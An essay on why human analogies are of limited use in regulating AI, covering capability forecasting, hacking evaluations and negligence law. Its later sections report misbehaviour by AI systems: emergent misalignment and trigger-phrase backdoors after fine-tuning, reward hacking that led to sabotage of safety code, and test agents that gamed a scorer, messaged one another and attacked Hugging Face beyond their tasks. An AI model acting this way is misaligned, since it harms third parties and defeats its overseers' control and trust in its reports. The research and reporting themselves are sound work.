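# Limits of Human Analogies in Regulating AI Systems with Unpredictable Capabilities

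## The case for regulating AI systems as we regulate people

A human analogy in the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is an argument that a rule made for people should also apply to an AI system because both share the feature that justifies the rule. Such arguments are common. Some doctors propose that software that gives medical advice should sit the exams that doctors sit, and some lawyers would hold a company responsible for its chatbot as it is for its staff. The analogies matter most for systems that learn from data, because their abilities can surprise even the companies that build them. Nobody can predict in detail what other people will do either, and societies manage this mainly by holding people responsible for harm, testing their competence and supervising their work.

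### People are unpredictable too

The case for applying these rules to AI systems starts from how little anyone knows about how people make decisions. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that bank officers who turn down loans, and judges who estimate whether defendants will reoffend, rely heavily on hunches below the level of conscious belief. It quotes a researcher who says that much of a lending decision forms in the first few seconds, and that well-groomed applicants do better than dishevelled ones. When asked for reasons, people are often wrong about their own motives and invent a justification afterwards. How the brain works is also still largely unknown.

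Courts and agencies ask officials to give ordinary practical reasons for a decision, perhaps a few sentences on the factor that mattered most, and let the losing party appeal. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they think AI already meets the human standard in some respects and that demanding to see a system's inner workings may set the bar higher than is useful. They apply the same comparison to bias, treating compulsory software upgrades as the counterpart of continuing education for professionals.

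Refusing to use an algorithm may also do harm. Researchers whose work was reported in The Psychologist argue that if an algorithm is more accurate than a person, holding it to stricter transparency standards could be "detrimental to social welfare". The writer of that report cautioned that the condition about accuracy is important.

The law lets people fly aircraft or perform surgery if they qualify, accept supervision and answer for the harm they do. It has never required them to be predictable or to understand how their own minds work. If we tolerate unpredictability in a surgeon under those rules, it is not obvious why we should refuse to tolerate it in a machine that does the job equally well.

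In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) respond that legal systems rely on individual accountability and deterrence after the fact, but punishment cannot "reform" an AI system. They conclude that liability after harm occurs is not enough and that someone has to oversee the system in advance. They cite thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants, as a warning against waiting for harm to appear.

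Stanovsky and colleagues are right that sanctions cannot deter a model, which has no money to lose and serves no sentence. But sanctions can still influence the developer (the organisation that trains the model or places it on the market) and the deployer (the organisation or person that puts it to use). A developer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to test for longer, retrain the model or withdraw it. Much existing law works in this indirect way. For example, an employer who pays for a careless driver's accidents has a reason to choose and train drivers more carefully. For their objection to extend to developers, Stanovsky and colleagues would need to show that a developer under threat of liability cannot tell which precautions to take. They come close to this elsewhere in the paper, where they argue that a failure in a car or a drug leads scientists to correct the theory behind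 the safety rules, and that deep learning has no such theory to correct. That objection is better than the one about punishment, and it is more about whether developers can foresee harm than whether sanctions can deter them.

Their own remedy for high-risk uses is a human operator who oversees the system, intervenes and is accountable. This brings back two of the methods for governing people, but applies them to the operator instead of the machine, where the analogy had applied them.

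### How a learned system gets its abilities

How much a developer can foresee depends on how the system came about. In older software, programmers wrote the rules and set their weights by hand, so the system did nothing that the design had not provided for. (Zerilli and colleagues concede that even simple rules could interact in ways that were hard to untangle afterwards.) A learned system is an AI system whose behaviour comes from training on data. At its core there is usually a neural network, which is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. The network turns its input, say the words of a question, into a list of numbers X. It multiplies X by the first layer's table of weights, W₁, passes the result through a fixed function φ, and does the same again with each further layer up to the last, W_k:

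output = φ( … φ( φ( X · W₁ ) · W₂ ) … · W_k )

Engineers train a network by running it on huge numbers of examples and scoring its output against a target, such as the next word in a text. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of weights to improve the score. The engineers choose the data, the target and the layout of the layers, but they do not choose the features the network will rely on or list the tasks it should be able to do.

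Any regularity in the training data that raises a model's score can end up in its weights. Stanovsky and colleagues cite a model that tended to answer yes to any question containing the words "Do you see a", whatever came next, and another that labelled all sports pictures as tennis. Training can also produce abilities that nobody asked for. For regulation, a capability is a task that a system can do under some realistic conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. Some capabilities have appeared in stronger models though nobody had predicted them from weaker ones. In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Balkin (2015) adds sources of surprise that have little to do with learning: many people write and modify the software, updates arrive over the network, and the system keeps taking in new data after it is sold.

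Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* uses this difference in origin to reply to Zerilli and colleagues. Hill does not dispute that people are as opaque as machines, but argues that human opacity evolved slowly, in similar environments, and is much the same from one person to the next. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and serve different goals, so their hidden processes may go wrong in ways that no person's would. Hill writes that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while an AI system may find new ways to be racist and to hide it. Hill would not entrust decisions to a new kind of human who varied as much and changed as fast as AI systems do, either.

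The paper offers no measurements, and part of it relies on scenarios of AI catastrophe that Hill admits are open to doubt. Those scenarios are not needed for the narrower point that human unpredictability is manageable partly because it falls within a range that courts, examiners and employers know from long experience.

### What makes a legal analogy hold

A legal analogy links a source case, where the rule is settled, to a target case, where it is in doubt, through a description that fits both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that this description has to bear on the legal issue. For example, knives are like guns if the issue is weapons, but like teaspoons if the issue is cutlery.

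The reason for the original rule determines which description of a case is relevant. In English law, for example, provocation long reduced murder to manslaughter. A person who killed under threat of death might ask for the same reduction. If the rule exists because the law makes allowances for human frailty in general, the request is somewhat persuasive. But the provoked killer has lost self-control, and the victim has played a part in the killing. If those facts justify the leniency, the analogy fails, because someone who kills under duress decides to kill, and the victim may have done nothing.

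An analogy also weakens as the description that the two cases share becomes more abstract. If people may lawfully consent to a tattoo, they can very probably consent to decorative branding. The lawfulness of boxing gives much less support for the lawfulness of sadomasochism, although both involve deliberate injury.

Surgeons, stock markets, language models and the weather are all unpredictable, so unpredictability alone is too abstract a similarity to justify regulating AI systems as we regulate people. To be useful in law, the comparison has to identify why a particular rule works on unpredictable people and then establish whether that reason also applies to AI systems. The answer may well differ from rule to rule.

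### The three methods and what they assume

One of the most detailed proposals for applying the whole set of rules for people to AI comes from medicine. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes licensing generative AI much as American authorities license physicians and nurse practitioners. US regulators currently treat clinical AI as a medical device. That suits a narrow tool from a single manufacturer, but a general-purpose product may combine one company's model with a second company's fine-tuning and a third's plug-ins. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill introduced in Congress, would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off. The following entries come from the proposal's point-by-point comparison, published by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health-economics institute.

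| Method | Human clinician | Proposed counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | State boards can fine a clinician or suspend or revoke the licence; clinicians, health systems and manufacturers may be liable | A digital board can order patches or revoke the licence; the supervising clinician and institution are liable for higher-risk functions, the developer where the system has more autonomy |
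| Competence testing | Accredited degree and national board exams | Technical validation against predefined competencies, with updated benchmarks every year |
| Supervision | Supervised clinical training; supervision agreements for some professions | Supervised pilot in accredited centres, then guidance on clinician oversight for each function |

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed the approach in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). Bergman described to Penn LDI how it would work in a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. An AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination. Next, it would see a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. It would then receive a licence for defined tasks, such as taking histories and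 recommending next steps. It would have to renew the licence every year or two.

Each method assumes something about the person it governs. Holding people responsible for harm assumes that they can foresee it and that the prospect of a sanction can deter them. Most adults meet both conditions well enough. When a learned system does the damage, only the people and companies around it can meet them, and Balkin names many candidates, including the owner, the operator, the retailer, the hardware designer and the programmers. Any of them could foresee that some injury would eventually happen, but how and when it would happen is much harder to foresee, so the threat of liability may give even the right company little guidance.

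Competence testing assumes that success on a sample of tasks predicts success on others. A board exam covers only a small part of medicine, but examiners can accept this because the candidates have had similar schooling, and because a person who can reason through a hard case can usually handle similar, easier ones. A network's training does not guarantee that its abilities will occur together as a person's do, and Stanovsky and colleagues argue that test results cannot support predictions about other tasks without a causal theory of the system.

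Supervision works only if the supervisor can recognise an error in time to stop it. A senior doctor watching a junior one has probably made the same mistakes and works at roughly the same pace, but a clinician checking a model's output may face unfamiliar errors in fluent prose, and many more of them per hour. Stanovsky and colleagues fear that the overseer will become a "rubber stamp". Deployers may also have an economic reason to reduce supervision. Bergman argues that AI which only assists clinicians can never add more capacity than the supply of clinicians allows, and that only systems working with little or no supervision can make up a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians.

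Exams, supervision and liability each make up for gaps in the others when they are used to regulate human doctors. An exam can be limited because a supervisor will catch some of what it misses, and if supervision fails, the patient can still sue. With AI, this combination may offer less protection than it appears to, because a single unanticipated failure could go undetected by both the exam and the supervisor, and a court could then be unable to find anyone who should have foreseen it.

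### How the choice of analogy steers policy

The human analogy is one of many used for AI. *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 comparisons in current use, including brain, alien, slave, judge, weapon and electricity. Maas finds that such comparisons influence what engineers build, how scholars study AI's effects, which problems reach the regulatory agenda, how policymakers frame those problems, and how legislatures and courts respond.

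The analogy a court chooses can determine who is liable. If American courts liken a chatbot to a search engine, its maker may get some of the protection that a 1996 statute gives online services from liability for what their users post. If they treat the chatbot as a producer of content, the company is responsible for the chatbot's output. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals, and these comparisons have very different implications for whether the weapons are lawful.

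Metaphors have a limited effect on policy preferences. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order policies, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health measures. A smaller majority of the second group still favoured law and order. A metaphor is harder to discard once it is in a statute. American export controls of the 1990s set fixed thresholds for "high-performance computers" that did not account for computers improving. Maas therefore recommends asking which features a metaphor hides and what follows from hiding them. Comparing a model to a doctor, for example, hides the difference in scale, since a doctor's blind spot harms only that doctor's patients while a model's is present everywhere the model is used.

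Balkin calls the habit behind the human comparisons the substitution effect. People treat robots and AI systems as substitutes for humans, but only for certain purposes, and they may drop the pretence when it suits them. An employer may want a machine that does a worker's job but never joins a union or takes a coffee break. Balkin expects the same opportunism in court, where owners will claim credit for whatever their systems create and plead unpredictability when the systems injure someone. Courts might pretend that a machine had an intention so that they can apply the ordinary rules on employers' liability. Balkin considers this a legal fiction that is useful for dividing duties among the humans behind the machine.

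In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski (2023) frames the idea as a question of what the law should do when an AI system replaces a human actor, such as a driver, a doctor or a judge. Early legal writing on AI concentrated on that question. Regulators later treated AI as a source of risk that organisations should assess and reduce in advance for the benefit of society as a whole, as in the European Union's AI Act, still a draft when Kaminski wrote, and the voluntary frameworks of Singapore and the United States. They did so partly by analogy with environmental harm, which is also diffuse and hard to trace to a cause. Kaminski accepts that this analogy fits well in many ways but points out that if lawmakers leave out liability, injured people get no compensation, offenders face too little deterrence, and no lawsuit brings out the internal documents that an agency missed. Kaminski would keep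 liability alongside risk regulation.

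## How far an AI system's capabilities can be predicted

Calling an AI system "unpredictable" can mean three things. People may be unable to predict when models will gain some capability, such as breaking into a company's network. They may be unable to predict what a particular model will do in a particular case, even one it has handled before. Or users may find uses for a system that its developer never considered. A legislator whose rule takes effect in two years mostly needs to know when capabilities will arrive, while a hospital cares more about what a model will do for its next patient. A court asking whether a developer could have foreseen an injury may need to know about all three.

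Researchers have the most data on timing, and part of that data is remarkably regular.

### Smooth loss, uneven tasks

A language model's first and longest stage of training is usually pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Engineers summarise its errors in a number called the loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the word that actually came next. Scaling laws are formulas that relate the loss to the size of the model and the amount of text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used one, which in slightly simpler notation is:

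L(p, d) = ε + a/p^α + b/d^β

Here p is the number of weights in the model, d is the amount of text, and ε is a floor that no amount of training removes. Researchers find a, b, α and β by fitting the formula to smaller training runs. The computation C that a run needs is proportional to p × d, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade a larger model against more text. At the best trade-off, the loss above the floor falls as a power of the computation:

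L − ε ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

Researchers at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that α was about 0.34 and β about 0.28, which makes the combined exponent about 0.15. At that value, a tenfold increase in computation removes about 30% of the loss above the floor, and a further tenfold increase removes about 30% of what remains.

Estimating a scaling law takes care. The two most influential studies disagreed about how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text, and as a result several early language models were trained on too little text for their size. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to very small models and found that tuning the training settings mattered most. They could not estimate the law reliably when they tried only 16 combinations of settings at each model size. Their estimate was accurate with 256 combinations, but they warn that small errors still compound when extrapolating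 to much larger models.

Regulators need to know how well a model will perform particular tasks. The loss itself is of little use to them, because errors in predicting words do not in themselves harm anyone. Task performance changes much less regularly than loss as a model grows, and the score on a particular task may climb steadily, level off or even fall. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

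Loss is an average over every kind of text, so a model could become much better at the few words that depend on arithmetic while its loss barely changed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models with the same average loss can still differ in where their errors fall, which may reflect different abilities. However, according to research that Lourie and colleagues rely on, models with the same loss have the same capabilities, whatever their size or design, provided that they learned from the same data. This helps a forecaster only if they already know which capabilities go with a loss that no model has yet reached.

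### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, made the irregular cases central to the debate. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, scores on three-digit arithmetic stayed close to zero for small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 as training computation increased, then rose sharply for the version with 13 billion weights.

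A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of this came from the scoring. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which gave no credit unless the whole answer was exactly right. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly right answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

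A scoring rule that counts only fully correct tasks can turn a modest improvement on each step into a large jump in the score. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and a model has the same chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 80%, the model completes the task about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If it rises to 95%, the model completes the task about 60% of the time. An improvement of 15 percentage points per step therefore multiplies the completion rate by more than five, and the effect is stronger for longer tasks.

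| Chance of getting each step right | Ten-step task completed | 32-step task completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

The model is crude because real systems sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, which makes the curve less steep, and because a single very hard step can stop an attempt that would otherwise succeed. But it explains how Schaeffer and colleagues could be right about the measurements and a regulator could still worry about the jump. If harm occurs only when the whole task is completed, the exact-match score tracks the harm, and smooth improvement on the individual steps can raise the number of successful attacks from almost none to many within one or two generations of models.

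The smooth measure is useful as a warning, because someone who saw the per-step success rate rise from 80% to 90% would expect completed attacks to follow. To get that warning, however, testers must know the steps in advance, score them separately and run enough attempts. A model with a 70% success rate per step completes the ten-step task only about once in 35 tries, so a test with 20 tries will more often than not record no completions.

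Lourie and colleagues conclude from later studies that choosing a metric carefully reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it.

### Forecasting tasks, and the effect of further training

Recent research has largely shifted from whether emergence is real to how accurately a given score can be forecast. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network that uses the first fifth of a model's training run to predict the model's accuracy on 66 tasks for the rest of the run. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the standard method, which fits an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy. The standard method had the larger error even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. Its errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar models as on familiar ones.

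An error of two points is impressive, but the largest model in the test had 12 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards. The forecast also requires a fifth of the training run, so it cannot be made before training begins. Small errors grow over long tasks. If the forecast for each step of the ten-step task is 95%, give or take two points, the forecast for the whole task ranges from 48% to 74%.

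After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions, reason through problems or work in a particular field. This post-training can raise scores a great deal with little change in the pretraining budget. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how high scores can go after post-training. It uses results from about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. For each benchmark, it fits a curve that 98% of models with a given pretraining budget should fall below, then checks the curve against models released later.

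The ceiling held on four of the six benchmarks, where 96% to 100% of later models scored below it. In mathematics it kept rising. Later models beat the old ceiling more often than expected at the same pretraining budget, presumably because developers had found better ways to train models after pretraining. The gap between a pretrained model and the best post-trained one was small on a benchmark that mostly tests knowledge, but large in mathematics and instruction following.

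Zhang and colleagues mostly tested their performance ceilings one quarter ahead, on models no larger than those they had already seen. The ceilings are much less useful to a regulator who wants to know what a model ten times larger will do next year. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a new kind of training method could raise the ceiling for the same amount of computation. The amount of computation used in pretraining is therefore a fair guide to what a model knows but a poorer guide to how well it reasons.

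### Hacking ability in 2026

Computer hacking combines several of these difficulties, since an attack has many steps, depends on reasoning and draws on skills that developers are improving for other reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it could do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

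If all 32 steps were equally hard, three successes in ten attempts would imply about 96% accuracy on each step. A model with 90% accuracy per step would finish about one attempt in thirty, so it would probably fail all ten. Ten attempts are too few to estimate these numbers precisely, but they suggest that the difference between failing and succeeding may have been a modest difference in accuracy per step.

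In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On the seven-month estimate, the same ability to exploit flaws would have arrived around November 2026 anyway. Seven months is a long time for someone responsible for a hospital's computers, but an ability that arrives seven months early is much less surprising than one that no trend had pointed to.

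The trend also changed. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new projection. The first estimate implies that task length grows almost threefold in a year, and the second implies nearly sixfold growth.

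The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. If so, developers could truthfully tell a regulator that they were not training their models to hack, and the regulator could still be surprised by the models' hacking ability.

AISI responded to Mythos by building harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s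 GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models some extra access at the start. The result is therefore evidence about capability and does not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the favourable conditions alone cannot explain the newer models' success.

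The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looks much less abrupt in the security company Irregular's own tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real systems rose from 14% to 63% on the easy level, from 15% to 30% on the medium level and from 17% to 39% on the hard level. Neither model solved any elite-level tasks. In a separate set of tests that require a full attack from start to finish, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

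The same step between models took AISI's score from zero to all completed runs and roughly doubled several of Irregular's. The tests differ in more than their scoring, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is what one would expect from the ten-step arithmetic. GPT-5.6 Sol's score would have given no warning to an agency that had seen only AISI's network, whereas graded tests would have shown an older model already succeeding at some real attacks.

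A developer can be uncertain about a model's capabilities even after finishing it. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that its preliminary tests could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level, at which a model can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

### A hundredfold in two years

The best-known attempt to forecast general AI progress tracks the length of tasks that models can complete. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore fails about half the time on tasks that take people an hour, and may itself spend more or less than an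 hour on them.

The length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to early 2025 and was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

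Suppose a legislature takes two years to turn a proposal into a law in force. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would double about 6.7 times in that period and grow roughly a hundredfold, from 27 hours to about 2,700, well over a year of full-time work. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would grow about elevenfold. The abilities of surgeons and lorry drivers do not change this much in the time it takes to pass a law on licensing them.

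Critics have challenged this figure on several grounds. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend to account for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that still implies anywhere from about 67-fold to 170-fold growth in the horizons over two years. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months, so such an error would shift a forecast's dates by only that much.

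Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether multiplying a task's length by the same factor always adds the same difficulty for a machine. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose with task length in an almost straight line on METR's scale. The finding casts more doubt on some of the early growth in time horizons than on growth at today's lengths, although no one can check whether the line holds for tasks longer than those in the data.

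A more damaging objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work followed the same trend with a delay, a 33-fold gap would amount to about 18 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026, so the gap may be widening. A regulator concerned with AI in ordinary offices should probably expect slower change than METR's rate implies. A regulator concerned with hacking has less reason to expect this, because hacking resembles the benchmark tasks in that the attacker finds out at once whether an attempt worked.

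Epoch AI has found a similar unevenness. The three measures on which it detected faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics. In these fields, a computer can check answers, so developers can train systems with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

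The rate of progress could also change again. METR studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic and found that capabilities there are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI doing some of the research. Progress that speeds up further progress is unlikely to follow a straight line, even on a logarithmic chart. A change of rate also caused the largest errors in AISI's earlier forecasts.

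### Training for one thing and changing another

None of these trends describes how a model will behave. The same model can do different things when given the same task. Mythos got through The Last Ones in three attempts and failed in seven, and a 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Forecasts at this level estimate rates, much as an insurer can estimate how many drivers will crash without knowing which ones.

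Measured rates of behavior help predict what a model will do only as long as the model stays the same. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) shows that a small change can affect behavior well beyond its subject. The researchers started with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or the place of AI in the world. When asked open questions on such subjects, the retrained model sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected and about 6% of the time on a broader set, while the original model almost never did.

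Betley and colleagues ran controls to find the cause. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the model did not develop the wider bad behaviour, so the flawed code alone was not responsible. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user. In another version of the examples, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. That model behaved badly on other subjects only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found little wrong.

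Other groups soon reproduced the effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports it in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and some had as few as half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI found that a pattern of internal activity associated with villainous characters in the training text helped to produce the behaviour. They largely reversed it by training on a few hundred examples of good conduct.

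In these experiments, the researchers had deliberately chosen bad training data. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that bad behaviour can spread without such data. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests and trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and in 12% of trials it also sabotaged code meant for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely kept the cheating from leading to other bad behaviour.

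The effect is well established, but its size is hard to predict because it varies with the model, the data and even the wording around the examples. Regulating it is difficult because the party who causes the change may be a small deployer with a narrow purpose. For example, a company that fine-tunes another company's model for the kind of medical product Bressman and colleagues want to license might test only the medical tasks it trained the model for.

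### What users find

Even when a model does not change, its users can discover behaviour that its developer did not expect. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from a European think tank, gives an example from ChatGPT, which gained a million users in five days. Two researchers discovered that if they asked it to repeat certain obscure strings, including one person's online user name, it replied with an unrelated number or a definition of another word. The behaviour was harmless, but ChatGPT's developer had not known about it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that some of a model's abilities are discovered only after a million people have it.

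CFG illustrates the underlying asymmetry with lying. One lie in a hundred tests is strong evidence that a model can lie, but a hundred honest answers prove only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. A model that lies 3% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all hundred tests, and if users behaved exactly like testers, it would lie about 30,000 times in a million conversations. But users word requests differently from testers, connect the model to other software and, in some cases, work hard to make it misbehave.

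Developers can expect users to discover unexpected capabilities, but can usually say little about which ones. The best-supported kinds of surprise are these discoveries, uneven progress on individual tasks, and changes in a model's behavior after narrow training. The evidence is weaker for the older claim that abilities appear suddenly as models grow, because tests that give partial credit often reveal progress that pass-or-fail scores hide. Forecasters predict pretraining loss well, and scores on knowledge tests a few months ahead fairly well. They can also say with some confidence that models will handle much longer software tasks in two years, though how much longer is uncertain. They cannot yet predict the month in which a model will first manage a specific dangerous task, and when recent forecasts of hacking ability were wrong, they mostly predicted it too late.

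## Fault, intention and foreseeable harm

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. It is the usual basis for suing a person or company that meant no harm. A negligence claim depends largely on foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated that kind of harm. The court must decide what a careful developer would have guarded against, which does not require an exact forecast of a model's abilities.

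### The steps of a negligence claim

The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. Rane notes in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that lawyers traditionally discuss foreseeability under causation, but now also discuss it under duty.

In American law, people ordinarily owe a duty of reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Foreseeability can extend this duty to protecting people from someone else's conduct. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a particular woman, and later killed her. The Supreme Court of California held that therapists in that position can owe the victim a duty, partly because the danger was so foreseeable. By the same reasoning, a developer whose own tests show that a model tends to attack other people's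 computers would find it hard to deny that it owes those people a duty.

A defendant breaches the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Foreseeability enters through P and L, because the court asks what a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand. Suppose that sealing off a test network costs $2 million and that a break-out would do $50 million of damage. If the developer should have put the chance of a break-out at 10%, the expected loss is $5 million and leaving the network unsealed is negligent. At 1% the expected loss is $500,000 and it is not. Courts seldom have figures like these, but they weigh the same things.

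One of the two parts of causation requires the claimant to show that the harm would not have happened but for the breach. Rane points out that when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, even its makers may be unable to say exactly what went wrong inside the system. This is less of an obstacle if the complaint is about a missing safeguard, since an independent emergency brake might have prevented the collision whatever the network was computing. But a claimant who complains about the training data faces a serious obstacle, because they must show that different data would have produced different behaviour.

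The other part, proximate cause, limits liability to results of a foreseeable kind. Legal realists, who are sceptical of formal doctrine, have long argued that judges use proximate cause to disguise a moral judgement about who should pay. If so, a court that thinks a developer behaved badly may be more likely to find the harm foreseeable.

A claim can fail solely because of the type of damage. Courts readily compensate injuries to people and damage to property, but in negligence cases they are much more reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, such as a company's bill for investigating a break-in, however foreseeable that loss was.

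### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An agent is a program that uses a model and other software to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the trouble usually began when an unintended fault in the benchmark made agents' tasks impossible. These agents looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer. About 1,200 agents found a way to message each other and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of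 them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked, even though they noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. One agent declined to take part and called the activity malicious, according to the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

The evidence has limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

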